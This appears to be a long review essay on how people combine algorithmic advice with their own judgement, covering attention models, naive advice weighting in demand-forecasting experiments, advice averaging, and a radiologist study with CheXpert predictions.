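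### When free and correct information does harm

Overall accuracy cannot fall in this model because a person who looks always stops at the same level of confidence. With λ = 1, they end up 73% accurate whether the case started at 30% or at 60%, and only the effort differs. Accuracy is higher still for cases that start outside the range. The curve of accuracy against starting probability is therefore flat in the middle and rises towards both ends. This curve is convex and, as in the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, convexity means that sharper information cannot lower average accuracy.

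Suppose that half of all cases are good, and that the machine rules out one case in six and raises the probability that each of the rest is good to 60%. Accuracy rises from 73% to 78%. But now suppose that the only way to investigate is a test that is right 70% of the time and costs 0.1. At even odds the test is worth using, because it raises accuracy from 50% to 70%. At 60% it adds only ten points, which is exactly what it costs, and Boyacı and colleagues assume that the person then skips it. The machine has ruled out a sixth of the cases, but the person no longer tests the others, so overall accuracy falls from 70% to 66.7%. Accuracy also falls if the machine raises the probability to between 60% and 62.5%, so the loss doesn't depend on the tie at 60%.

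Boyacı and colleagues use this example to argue against models with fixed tests, because they do not find it credible that free and correct information could lower accuracy. They seem to dismiss these models too quickly, since many real checks are all or nothing, such as ordering a blood test or calling an applicant's referee. Reading an application is also all or nothing in Dell'Acqua's model, which is why a better machine can make his recruiters less accurate. The two models predict different effects on accuracy largely because only Boyacı and colleagues' model lets people look a little less closely instead of not looking at all.

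Machine advice can lower accuracy even when people can finely adjust their attention. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that when a case can be in only two states, such as good or bad, machine advice never lowers the average payoff from decisions, for any available actions and payoffs. With three states, advice can lower it. In their example, 10% of patients are severely ill and gain 3 from a treatment, 30% are at low risk and gain 1, and the remaining 60% lose 3. A doctor with λ = 1 who examines patients alone treats about 86% of the severe cases, 44% of the low-risk cases and 1% of the patients whom the treatment harms. The average benefit is 0.364 per patient.

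If this doctor gets a machine that identifies every severe case without error, the doctor treats all of those cases and stops examining everyone else, because the small gain from finding low-risk patients no longer justifies the effort. The average benefit to patients falls to 0.300, because the doctor used to find low-risk patients while searching for severe cases and no longer searches. The doctor is still better off, because the payoff after subtracting effort rises from 0.12 to 0.30.

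Chen and colleagues also show that whenever some advice does harm, there is a series of increasingly informative machines for which decisions first get worse and then improve. Dell'Acqua's theorem has the same U shape, but it relies on an all-or-nothing check, which theirs does not. The danger is smaller in classification, where the only aim is to name the right category. In their model, advice never hurts if every category matters equally. If the stakes differ, advice can draw attention away from the most important distinctions only when there are at least four categories.

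All of these results assume that people know how reliable the machine is and draw the right conclusions from its input. Boyacı and colleagues also consider a machine that is sometimes wrong and a person who only partly trusts it. In their calculations, overall accuracy still never falls, but either kind of error can now rise, though never both at once, because bad news from the machine is no longer conclusive. Accuracy can fall if people misread the evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that advice can make decisions worse when people treat it as independent of what they already know, even though both rest on the same facts.

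### Experiments on workload and time pressure

Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, studied how people use an algorithm when customers are queuing. The participants (roughly 400, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*) recommended jokes to simulated customers in five rounds of five minutes. For each customer, they saw ratings of four jokes and chose one of eight others. Their pay depended on how much the customer liked the joke and how long the customer had waited. In the busy condition, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average. Some participants could click once to see an algorithm's choice, and the algorithm was either superior or inferior.

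In *Algorithm Reliance*, participants recommending jokes to customers in a queue used the algorithm more when it was better and when the queue was busier. Those with the superior algorithm recommended better jokes than those without one, while those with the inferior algorithm did slightly worse than those without one. Participants served customers faster with an algorithm than without one only when the queue was busy and the algorithm was superior, although everyone would have earned more by working faster. Participants in that condition became especially quick in the later rounds, when they increasingly defaulted to the algorithm.

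This can be reconciled with the prediction that machines add effort for the busiest people. The algorithm gave a complete answer, based on the same four ratings that the participants saw, to a question on which most people start out unsure, and advice of that kind also saves effort in the attention model. Advice adds effort only when it makes someone doubt a decision that they would otherwise have taken without looking, and Snyder and colleagues required a recommendation for every customer. The slightly worse jokes chosen with the inferior algorithm are harder to reconcile with the basic two-state theorem, though choosing among eight jokes is a more complex problem, in which advice can do harm even if it takes no effort to obtain.

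Learning may also explain the link between workload and reliance. In *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, an earlier version of the work, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2022) found that the effect of a busy queue grew over time. They attributed this to the extra practice and feedback that busy participants got. Someone who has served more customers has had more chances to find out that the algorithm is good. The attention model doesn't include learning, so a test of it would have to give both groups the same number of cases.

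A time limit has a similar effect on people who read images. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experiment, participants gave advice an average weight of 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one (p = 0.017). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports 0.49 and 0.55 for what appears to be the same experiment, so the two papers should not count as separate confirmations. Participants' confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 and 3.63 on a five-point scale.

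People may be right to give the advice more weight under time pressure. If 0.48 was the right weight without a time limit, and the person's errors are unrelated to the software's, then 0.54 is right when haste raises the person's average squared error by 27%. An increase of that size would not be surprising under a deadline. To show that time pressure causes over-reliance, researchers would need to find that people follow wrong advice more often than their own hurried judgement warrants, which they cannot determine from average weights.

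Some newer studies assume that time pressure increases reliance on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) gave 20 people one hour and another 20 people four hours to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. It used the comparison to validate a new measure of reliance, assuming that a valid measure should be higher for people with less time. The scores therefore cannot be independent evidence that time pressure increases reliance.

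### Signs that advice can raise attention

Some field evidence supports the mechanism that Boyacı and colleagues describe. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises 39 papers in *Management Science*, includes a study by Bianchi and Brière of investors with a robo-adviser. The program alerted investors when their portfolios had drifted too far from target and left the decision to them. Those who used it became more attentive to this drift, rebalanced more often and earned higher returns. They resemble the loan officer who opens a file because the machine has flagged it. However, the data are observational, so the investors who used the program may have differed from the rest. A simple reminder might also have worked as well as the advice.

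Two other studies in the same collection suggest that taking in a machine's information requires effort. Ben-David and colleagues examined an app that warned bank customers of a coming overdraft. Many customers did nothing, but more responded when the messages were simpler. Greiner and colleagues asked people to estimate Airbnb prices and found that performance pay increased both their effort and their reliance on an algorithm. If advice simply replaced effort, people who tried harder might be expected to rely on it less, so the result makes more sense if using advice well takes effort too. Chen and colleagues include the effort of interpreting advice in their model and find that making interpretation easier can also lower the quality of decisions.

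### How to tell the accounts apart

Faster decisions with confident advice fit both the attention model and the account in which good advice makes people careless. Slower decisions are more informative. Dell'Acqua's recruiters slowed down with the weaker AI, and radiologists in an experiment discussed below read slightly more slowly with AI than without it. But they may have spent the extra time reading the advice, which the model assumes takes no time. A better measure would count what people examine in the case itself, such as the pages they open or the tests they order.

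A direct test would use cases that people ignore when they have no machine. An experimenter could tell participants that only 20% of applications are good, confirm that those without a machine reject most of them unread, and give others a machine that checks one component. The attention model predicts that the machine will make people open more applications, and that a moderate time limit will strengthen this effect. If they opened the same number or fewer, that would be evidence against the model. A positive result would rule out a general loss of attention but would not show which model is right, since Dell'Acqua's recruiter would also start reading when given a machine if good candidates were so rare that nobody read applications without one.

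Another test would hold the probability fixed and vary its source. One group would learn from past records that half of a set of applications are good, and another would get the same figure from a machine. In the attention model only the probability matters, so both groups should examine the applications equally closely. Dell'Acqua's formal model implies the same. If people looked less closely because the figure came from a machine, that would be evidence of a kind of complacency that neither model includes.

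The models differ on how accurate people should be once they have the advice. If checking comes in fixed amounts, accuracy should drop suddenly at the point where people stop checking. If attention is adjustable, there should be no drop. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of a drop in their Wikipedia experiment, which favours adjustable attention. Their figures are also close to those from the simple two-state formula. Suppose people stopped looking once they were 64% confident, which was their accuracy when the AI's estimate was 57%. The formula then predicts that they would be right 76% of the time when the estimate was 24%, and 81% of the time when it was 81%. These predictions are two or three points above the reported figures.

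The effort results fit less well, because participants who saw the AI's estimates still looked up most of the statements, far more than one would expect of people who save their attention for the doubtful ones. Some may have enjoyed looking things up or found it easy. Averaging over people who find attention more or less effortful could also hide sudden drops and flat stretches in individual results. Researchers would need to observe the same person's effort and accuracy at many different probabilities to find out.

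## Do people know when to trust their own information over the machine's?

The attention models assume that people draw the right conclusions from what they have read. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) examine one way people may fail to do so. They study people who have their own estimate, a machine's estimate and some private information. They hypothesise that people blend the two estimates in much the same proportion every time, whether or not their private information is useful in that case. They call this naive advice weighting.

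### The same weight in every case

Written as a formula, the habit is

final estimate = λ · machine + (1 − λ) · own

where λ is the weight on advice. The naive part is that λ stays constant. A more discerning person would use a different λ for each case, near 0 when their private information is decisive and near 1 when they know nothing that the machine doesn't.

The participants in these experiments forecast the demand for products. Demand followed an equation with two features:

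demand = 131 + 1.6 · public + 0.75 · private

The machine used only the public feature, while participants could see both. If the public feature is 50, the machine predicts 131 + 80 = 211, whatever the private feature is. If the private feature is 100, demand is 286. A participant who guesses 260 and has λ = 0.3, close to the average in advice experiments, makes a final estimate of 245. For a second product with the same public feature but a private feature of 4, demand is 214. If the participant guesses 190, the final estimate is 196.

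| | Private feature = 100 | Private feature = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual demand | 286 | 214 |
| Machine | 211 (75 too low) | 211 (3 too low) |
| Own guess | 260 (26 too low) | 190 (24 too low) |
| Blend with λ = 0.3 | 245 (41 too low) | 196 (18 too low) |
| Better of the two estimates | 260 (26 too low) | 211 (3 too low) |
| Machine plus the participant's own allowance for the private feature | 284 (2 too low) | 214 (exact) |

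A participant who always gives the machine's advice a weight of 0.3 relies on it too much for the first product, where ignoring it would have been better, and too little for the second, where the participant should have copied it. Researchers would therefore conclude that people trust machines too much if they tested only products like the first, and too little if they tested only products like the second.

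Even the right weight for each product would leave an error of 26 on the first one, because any blend of the machine's 211 and the participant's 260 falls between those numbers, and demand was 286. From the second product to the first, the private feature rises by 96 and the participant's guess rises by 70, or 0.73 per unit, which is almost exactly right. But the participant puts the part of demand that comes from the public feature at about 187 instead of 211. The gap of 49 between the participant and the machine on the first product is therefore 73 units of real information minus a mistake of 24 about something the machine gets right. Moving 30% of the way towards the machine discards 30% of each. The estimate in the last row of the table is the machine's 211 plus only what the private feature is worth, which keeps all of the information without the mistake.

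### The three studies

In the first study, 359 online participants in three conditions forecast demand for 20 products while they could see the machine's predictions. Balakrishnan and colleagues found the bias they had expected, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The tendency towards a constant weight need not mean that each person shifts by the same fraction every time. Older experiments with human advisors suggest a more irregular pattern. According to Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Soll and Larrick found that people chose one of the two estimates in nearly half of cases, averaged them equally in about a fifth, and used some other weighting in the rest. Someone who switches between these strategies without regard to their private information has the same problem as someone who always uses a weight of 0.3, because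 over many cases neither person's average weight changes with that information.

Feedback on results did not correct this error, and the worked example may explain why. The participant sees that the machine was off by 75 on the first product and resolves to trust it less, then sees that it was almost perfect on the second and resolves to trust it more. Both lessons are about the machine in general, so the weight the participant gives it drifts around some middling value. To learn when to trust the machine, the participant would have to sort past products by the size of the private feature and compare the two forecasters within each group, which is hard to do in one's head for 20 products.

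A participant who learned the best constant weight would not gain much either. Suppose one product in ten is like the first and the rest are like the second. The constant weight with the lowest average squared error is then 0.51. Moving from 0.3 to 0.51 cuts average squared error by only 6%, and it raises the error from 41 to 51 for the products where the participant knows something important.

Feedback can still correct a person's general level of trust. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which telling managers how well they had hired raised the share who delegated hiring to an algorithm from 34% to 50%. Those managers were deciding whether to use the algorithm at all. A score can reveal overconfidence in one's own judgement, but it doesn't show in which cases a person should trust that judgement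 over the algorithm's.

In the second study, with 521 participants, naming the feature that the algorithm used reduced prediction error by 25%, but stating the size of its training data did not help. This is probably because the amount of training data bears only on how good the algorithm is overall, so at most it shifts λ for every product. People who know the feature can tell which of the two pieces of information in front of them the algorithm has already used, and so when they have a reason to depart from its prediction.

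Balakrishnan and colleagues call this feature transparency. It is easy for an organisation to provide, because participants needed only a list of the model's inputs, not an explanation of how it worked or why it gave a particular forecast. Dargnies and colleagues found that transparency had surprisingly little effect on the acceptance of hiring algorithms. This does not contradict the first result, because knowing a machine's inputs may help people adjust its answers even if it does little to make them like it.

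The third study tested a stronger intervention, meant to stop people from weighing the two forecasts against each other at all. It encouraged them to use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the machine (the last row of the table), and error fell by 34%. The 25% and 34% reductions come from separate experiments, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much the stronger intervention adds.

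### Asking only for the adjustment

An organisation can also have an algorithm combine human and machine information instead of leaving that to people. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) consider an algorithm that uses a person's forecast as one of its inputs. The person is usually asked for a direct forecast, such as "How many will we sell?" The researchers propose asking instead how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for what only the person knows, an amount they call the private information adjustment.

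A simplified version of their argument runs as follows. Let v be the average squared error that the algorithm makes because it lacks the private information, and suppose it handles the public information perfectly. The person makes random errors with both kinds of information. Call the average squared error a for the public part and b for the private part. If all these errors are unbiased and unrelated, the best use of a direct forecast is to start from the algorithm's figure and move a fraction v/(v+a+b) of the way towards the person's. This leaves an average squared error of

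v(a+b)/(v+a+b)

The adjustment never involves the person's reading of the public information, so a drops out, and the error that remains is

vb/(v+b)

The table gives both results for v = 100, which is the error of the algorithm with no human input.

| Error with public information (a) | Error with private information (b) | Error left with a direct forecast | Error left with an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
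| 100 | 25 | 56 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 67 | 50 |
| 25 | 25 | 33 | 20 |
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |

The advantage of the adjustment grows as people use public information less consistently and shrinks as they use private information less consistently. It disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster. Ibrahim and colleagues proved these relationships in their models, and their experiments with students and crowd workers supported them.

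The calculation also makes naive advice weighting look more reasonable. The best fraction to move towards a direct forecast is the same in every case. If the private effects and the errors all follow bell curves, someone who knows only the two forecasts can do no better than blend them with a constant weight. Weighting advice this way was a mistake in the demand experiments because participants could also see the private feature and could have worked out how much of the disagreement it explained. But a participant who doesn't know what the machine has already taken into account is in nearly the same position as someone who knows only the forecasts, which is probably why naming one feature made such a difference.

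In practice the right adjustment is harder to specify than in the example, where the machine's 211 doesn't reflect the private feature at all. When an algorithm is trained on past sales, its forecasts include the average effect of anything missing from its data. Suppose a supermarket's algorithm has no data on football matches, and there is a match near the shop every second Saturday. Its Saturday forecasts already include half of the extra sales that a match brings. A manager who knows the match schedule should add the other half on match days and subtract half on the other Saturdays. A manager who has been told only that the algorithm has no data on football would probably add the whole effect on match days and leave the other Saturdays' forecasts unchanged.

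In *Managerial Insight and "Optimal" Algorithms*, another paper in the special issue, Flicker keeps the manager's direct forecasts, converts them into a range of likely demand corrected for the manager's usual biases, and calculates the order from that range. Across eight experiments, some of which gave people their private information as images or sounds, the method did better than both the people's own orders and the algorithmic benchmarks. The method suits information that a manager can recognise but would struggle to express as a number to add or subtract.

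### The case for simple averaging

Psychologists who study human advice have long defended a rule that looks even more naive: weighting both estimates equally. Soll and Larrick, as Bednarik and Schultze summarise them, argue that people are often poor at telling which of two estimates is better. Averaging does not require that judgement, and it partly cancels errors in opposite directions. Picking one estimate is better only when the difference in ability is large and easy to see, and its advantage is greater when both parties share a bias that averaging cannot remove.

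Bednarik and Schultze also allow unequal weights. Let m be the advisor's average squared error divided by the person's own, and suppose the two sets of errors are unbiased and independent. The best weight on the advice is then 1/(1+m). Weighting the two estimates equally gives an average squared error of (1+m)/4 times the person's own. Equal weighting is therefore more accurate than either estimate alone as long as neither party's average squared error is three or more times the other's.

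People do not know m, however. If they believe it to be p times its true value, they give the advice a weight of 1/(1+pm), and the share of error that remains is

m(1+p²m)/(1+pm)²

The table applies their formulas to someone who overrates their own relative accuracy threefold (p = 3). Each figure is the person's squared error with advice as a percentage of their squared error without it.

| Advisor's squared error relative to the person's (m) | Averaging | Weighting with the true m | Weighting with p = 3 | Picking one with p = 3 |
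|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | 9% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 33% | 44% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 63% | 100% |
| 4 | 125% | 80% | 88% | 100% |

When a person and their advisor are similar in accuracy, averaging is nearly as accurate as ideal weighting and protects people from overrating their own judgement. When the advisor is ten times as accurate, averaging produces almost three times the error of following the advice. Bednarik and Schultze conclude that imperfect weighting is the best of the three strategies over a sizeable range of abilities and misjudgements. The advisors they consider are people, but the same mathematics applies to machines, and the top row describes a growing number of them.

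It also shows why people who get help from a good model often still do worse than the model. Collins's *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it* quotes Chris Snijders, who studied purchasing managers, as saying that experts who have a model usually perform somewhere between the model and experts without one. A constant weight of 0.3 predicts this result whenever the model's squared error is less than about 54% of the expert's. Above that level, the blend beats both because enough of the errors cancel.

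People often seem to overrate their own information. In the latest version of their Wikipedia experiment, Agarwal and colleagues attribute people's weak response to the AI more to overconfidence in their own information than to doubts about the AI. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when no machine was involved. People gave less weight to information that others had discovered than to equally relevant information they had found themselves. If this carries over to machines, telling people that an algorithm is accurate will not remove the problem, because they will still give too much weight to what they found themselves.

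Forming their own opinion may make people worse at using advice. Yaniv (2012) compared people who could form their own view of a question with "blindfolded" participants, who had only other people's opinions to go on. The blindfolded group gave more accurate estimates in all three studies because they weighed the opinions evenly, while the others favoured their own. They were also less confident, and didn't know they were more accurate. Asking for a private information adjustment has some of the same benefit, since the person never produces a complete forecast and so has less to defend. But fully blindfolding people would exclude the private information they were asked to contribute.

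The defence of averaging therefore doesn't extend to the demand experiments. It depends on people being unable to tell which estimate is better, and a private feature of 100 instead of 4 is the sort of clue that lets them tell. Averaging also relies on errors that fall on both sides of the truth. In the worked example both forecasts are too low for both products, so the average has to be worse than the better of the two. Equal weights are a sensible default when two estimates draw on similar information and nobody knows who is more reliable, but they make poor use of a fact that only one side has.

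### Outside the experiment

The demand task was unusually simple. It had two features: one that only the participant saw, and one that the algorithm used as well as possible. The online participants had no experience of the products and nothing at stake beyond their pay. A shop's buyer may have dozens of pieces of information and not know which ones the algorithm has in full and which it has indirectly. Telling the buyer what inputs the algorithm uses would then help less, although the buyer would also have more experience of how useful each piece is.

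The advice to adjust only for private information is too strict if the algorithm doesn't make the best possible use of its own inputs. Suppose the machine's average squared error on the shared information is a tenth of the person's. Blending their readings in the best proportion reduces the machine's error by only 9%, which is too little to be worth a manager's effort. If the two are equally good, blending halves the error. The ideal procedure in that case is to average the two readings of the shared information and then add the private part in full. This would be hard for someone filling in an order form, but a statistician could build it into the software. People also need some way to report an obvious mistake, such as a stock level entered as 5 instead of 50, even though the correct figure isn't private information in the usual sense.

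Before designing any of this, an organisation would want to know whether its experts have useful private information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, 2023) describes a statistical test for this. If 50 patients have the same recorded features, any algorithm trained on those features must give them all the same risk. If a doctor's predictions within that group still match the outcomes better than chance, the doctor is using something that is not in the records, perhaps without being able to say what. A positive result suggests that the doctor's judgement could improve the predictions of any algorithm built from the available data, even one more accurate than the doctor on average.

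Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turn the same idea into a method for combining human judgement with an algorithm's predictions. They use human judgement to separate cases that "look the same" to the algorithm. The weight on the human depends on how much human judgement has added among similar cases in the past, so nobody has to estimate it when making a decision. The weight can vary between groups of cases, an adjustment that people in the demand experiments failed to make. The method needs records of both the experts' predictions and the outcomes, and many organisations have kept neither.

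There is little field evidence, and no field test of naive advice weighting appears to exist. In surgery, Smith, Gwilym and colleagues note in a letter to *Annals of Surgery Open* that a systematic review by Berrigan and colleagues found only two studies, besides the reviewers' own, that measured the accuracy of clinicians, risk models and the two combined. The closest test in business is a large experiment at an American car-parts retailer, where letting staff adjust the inputs to an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The result supports the idea of feeding human knowledge into the algorithm instead of letting people overrule its output, but the experiment did not measure how staff weighed their own knowledge against the forecast.

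Kushwaha and Kesavan, two researchers who worked with that retailer, had already drawn a similar conclusion. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a possible division of labour in which buyers choose which products to stock and the algorithm uses those choices to distribute the stock among shops. The buyers' sense of what will sell would be used once, where it is most useful, and no one would have to compromise between two order quantities.

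In a field experiment by Liu and colleagues, summarised in the special issue's introduction, ride-hailing drivers were less likely to follow a recommended location when it conflicted with their own past experience there or with what other drivers were doing. This suggests that people at work depart from advice selectively, though perhaps for the wrong reasons. A driver may know about a closed road that is missing from the platform's data. But a few disappointing evenings at the airport can feel just as much like inside knowledge, even though they are a small sample and the platform probably has data from thousands of trips.

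Unlike online participants, employees also have a motive to look skilled to an employer. In the model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024), employers infer something about a worker's ability from whether the worker follows an algorithm. Workers with poor information would forecast best by copying the algorithm, but copying it suggests that they have nothing to add, so some override it. Feature transparency would not change this, because these workers already know that their information is poor. Asking for adjustments could make the problem worse if managers take a long run of zeros for idleness, even though zero may be the right adjustment for most products.

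## How do radiologists combine an AI prediction with their own reading?

In the demand experiments, the information the machine used was easy to separate from what only the participant had seen. In radiology, the two overlap because the AI's prediction and the doctor's reading are based on the same X-ray, although the doctor may also know about a cough or a blood test. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own reading. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance.

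### The experiment

The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system. For each condition on a list, they estimated the probability that the patient had it and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormal heart or central chest).

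Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers arranged the four resulting conditions in three ways.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 patients in each condition, none seen twice |
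| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without AI, then with it |

In Designs 2 and 3, the same radiologist reads the same patient's case with and without AI, a comparison needed to study how people revise an opinion. Design 2 works only if radiologists forget the AI's earlier predictions, which they seemed to do. Design 3 avoids that problem but doesn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of looking at the case a second time.

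The AI was CheXpert, a neural network from 2019 that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at 50 X-rays with its output. They seem to have worked about as carefully as usual, since they disagreed with the experts' verdict as often as the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays at Stanford.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so that verdict came from five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A condition counted as present if their five probability estimates averaged more than 50%. As with the panel in *Who Goes First?*, a finding that the experts generally miss counts as absent, which probably favours human readers over the AI. The specialists had also read the clinical history, so radiologists who saw the history may have agreed with them more partly because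 they had read the same notes. The main results held under several other definitions of the right answer, including one that kept only the 73% of cases on which the panel was clearly decided.

### Gains and losses that cancelled out

One measure of accuracy is how often a reader gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing scores 50%. The AI scored 85% and outperformed 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's reading scored 88%, so the radiologists' readings contained information that the AI's prediction lacked.

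Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the panel's verdict by 4%. Giving them the AI's predictions produced no significant improvement, although the predictions did influence them. Radiologists who saw the predictions gave probabilities 18% closer to the AI's than radiologists who did not.

On average, seeing the AI's prediction made little difference to radiologists' accuracy, because gains in some cases roughly cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists were more accurate with the prediction when the AI gave a condition a very low probability. They were less accurate, and made more wrong recommendations, when the probability was in the middle of the range.

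The losses are more surprising than the gains, because someone reasoning correctly would give an uncertain prediction little weight. Reduced effort probably doesn't explain the losses, because radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading.

### The updating equation

Their model uses log-odds. The odds of a condition are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% corresponds to 0, 20% to −1.39 and 80% to +1.39. The advantage of this scale is that a correct reasoner can take account of new evidence by simple addition. The model is

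reported log-odds = b · (AI log-likelihood ratio) + d · (own log-odds)

The radiologist's log-odds come from the reading without AI. The AI's log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly its prediction counts for or against the condition. It is positive if the prediction is more common among patients with the condition than among those without it. The weights b and d show how much the radiologist relies on each source.

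A radiologist who reasons correctly gives full weight to both the AI's evidence and their own (b = d = 1), but counts only what the AI's prediction adds to what they have already seen in the X-ray. The model allows for two kinds of error. The first is weighting the two sources unequally. Automation neglect means giving the AI's evidence less weight than one's own (b < d), and automation bias means giving it more (b > d). The second, signal dependence neglect, means treating the AI's evidence as independent of one's own although both come from the same image.

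Agarwal and colleagues estimated three versions of the model from 11,420 readings in designs 2 and 3. The last column shows how badly each version fits the readings.

| How the radiologist treats the AI's evidence | b | d | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of their own | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allowing for overlap on the condition in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Allowing for overlap across all conditions | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

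The version that makes no allowance for overlap fits the data far better than the others (p < 0.001). In this version, radiologists make both mistakes. They give the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserves, and they misjudge that evidence by ignoring its overlap with their own. The weight b is the same in every case, as in naive advice weighting, but here the strength of the evidence still varies from case to case.

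### A worked example

Suppose a radiologist estimates from an X-ray that a patient has a 20% chance of having a condition. The AI's prediction has a log-likelihood ratio of +0.8 on its own, which would raise that estimate. After accounting for the overlap between the prediction and the radiologist's reading, the ratio is −0.3, which would lower it.

The same prediction can count for the condition or against it, depending on what else one knows about the patient. About 15% of the cases in the experiment were positive. Evidence of +0.8 raises that probability to 28%, so the AI's prediction alone suggests a higher risk than average. But the radiologist has already seen the faint shadow that produced this prediction. If the AI usually gives a higher figure when such a shadow is a sign of disease, a figure this low is mildly reassuring.

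| | Evidence used | b | d | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoner | −0.3 | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| Under-weights the AI but allows for overlap | −0.3 | 0.26 | 1 | 19% |
| Gives full weight but ignores overlap | +0.8 | 1 | 1 | 36% |
| Radiologist with the estimated weights | +0.8 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 27% |

For the last row, the calculation is 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.88 × (−1.39) = −1.01, which corresponds to about 27%. The radiologist should have lowered their estimate from 20% to 16% but raised it instead.

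The second row shows why under-weighting alone cannot make assistance harmful. Someone who makes only this mistake adjusts their probability in the right direction but not far enough, so it ends up between the original probability and the correct one. If the adjustment changes their recommendation, a correct reasoner would have changed it too. Someone who ignores the overlap may adjust too far or in the wrong direction, so assistance can be harmful.

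The proof requires d to equal 1, and the estimate of 0.88 is slightly below that. The typical radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis, which means recommending follow-up when the probability exceeds one in three. With d = 0.88, a radiologist who starts between 31% and 33% would pass that threshold even if the AI's evidence were neutral. Ignoring the overlap has a larger effect. With the evidence in the example, a radiologist who starts at 27% ends at 34% and orders a follow-up, while someone who reasoned correctly would end at 22% and not order one.

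The two mistakes also appear to partly offset each other in the table. A radiologist who ignores the overlap makes a smaller error if they also give the AI little weight. A hospital that persuaded its radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the overlap, could therefore increase their errors in cases like this one.

### How well the model explains the results

Only 15% of cases were positive, so many middling AI predictions look like evidence for disease when taken alone. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own probabilities on average, but they should have lowered them according to the calculation for a correct reasoner. Of the three versions, only the one with signal dependence neglect reproduces this pattern.

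Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by how much the AI's evidence would mislead someone who ignored the overlap. The figures below show how seeing the AI's prediction changed the average gap between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, so negative numbers are improvements. The average gap in the experiment was 0.22.

| The AI's evidence, taken alone | Share of cases | Observed change | Correct reasoner | Estimated model |
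|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and is not overstated | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.018 |
| Points the right way but is overstated | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 | +0.001 |
| Points the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 | +0.023 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to +0.002. A correct reasoner would have gained 0.077, or about a third of the average gap. The estimated model predicts the sign of every change correctly but accounts for only a fifth of the improvement in the first row and almost none of the loss in the second. Some of the observed contrast may be due to chance, because the sorting depends on the radiologist's answer without AI, and an unusually poor answer is likely to be followed by a better one whether or not the AI helps.

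The evidence is stronger for automation neglect, which appears in all three versions of the model, than for signal dependence neglect. The evidence for signal dependence neglect comes from comparing the versions, a comparison the researchers had not registered in advance. It also assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reported capture everything their reading has in common with the AI's. However, the same version still performs best when the analysis includes every condition for which the AI made predictions.

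It is also unclear whether the radiologists reasoned badly or lacked information. Hullman and colleagues argue that a study can allege bias only if participants could have worked out the best answer. The radiologists had overall accuracy figures and 50 sample predictions, which is hardly enough to learn how closely the AI's errors correlate with their own. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the cause is faulty reasoning or mistaken beliefs about the AI. The distinction matters because better information could correct mistaken beliefs.

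### Dividing the cases instead

If radiologists gain little from seeing the AI's predictions, a hospital might do better to divide cases between radiologists and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to use the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per case and the AI nothing, and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

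For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Radiologists should decide more cases as that cost rises, but only 51% even when it is very high, and they should decide most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. When the cost is that high, dividing the cases this way leads to fewer costly mistakes than leaving them all to unassisted radiologists, and saves about $4.90 per case. If radiologists reasoned correctly and a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI alone would instead decide 21% of cases, and radiologists would decide the rest with the AI's prediction.

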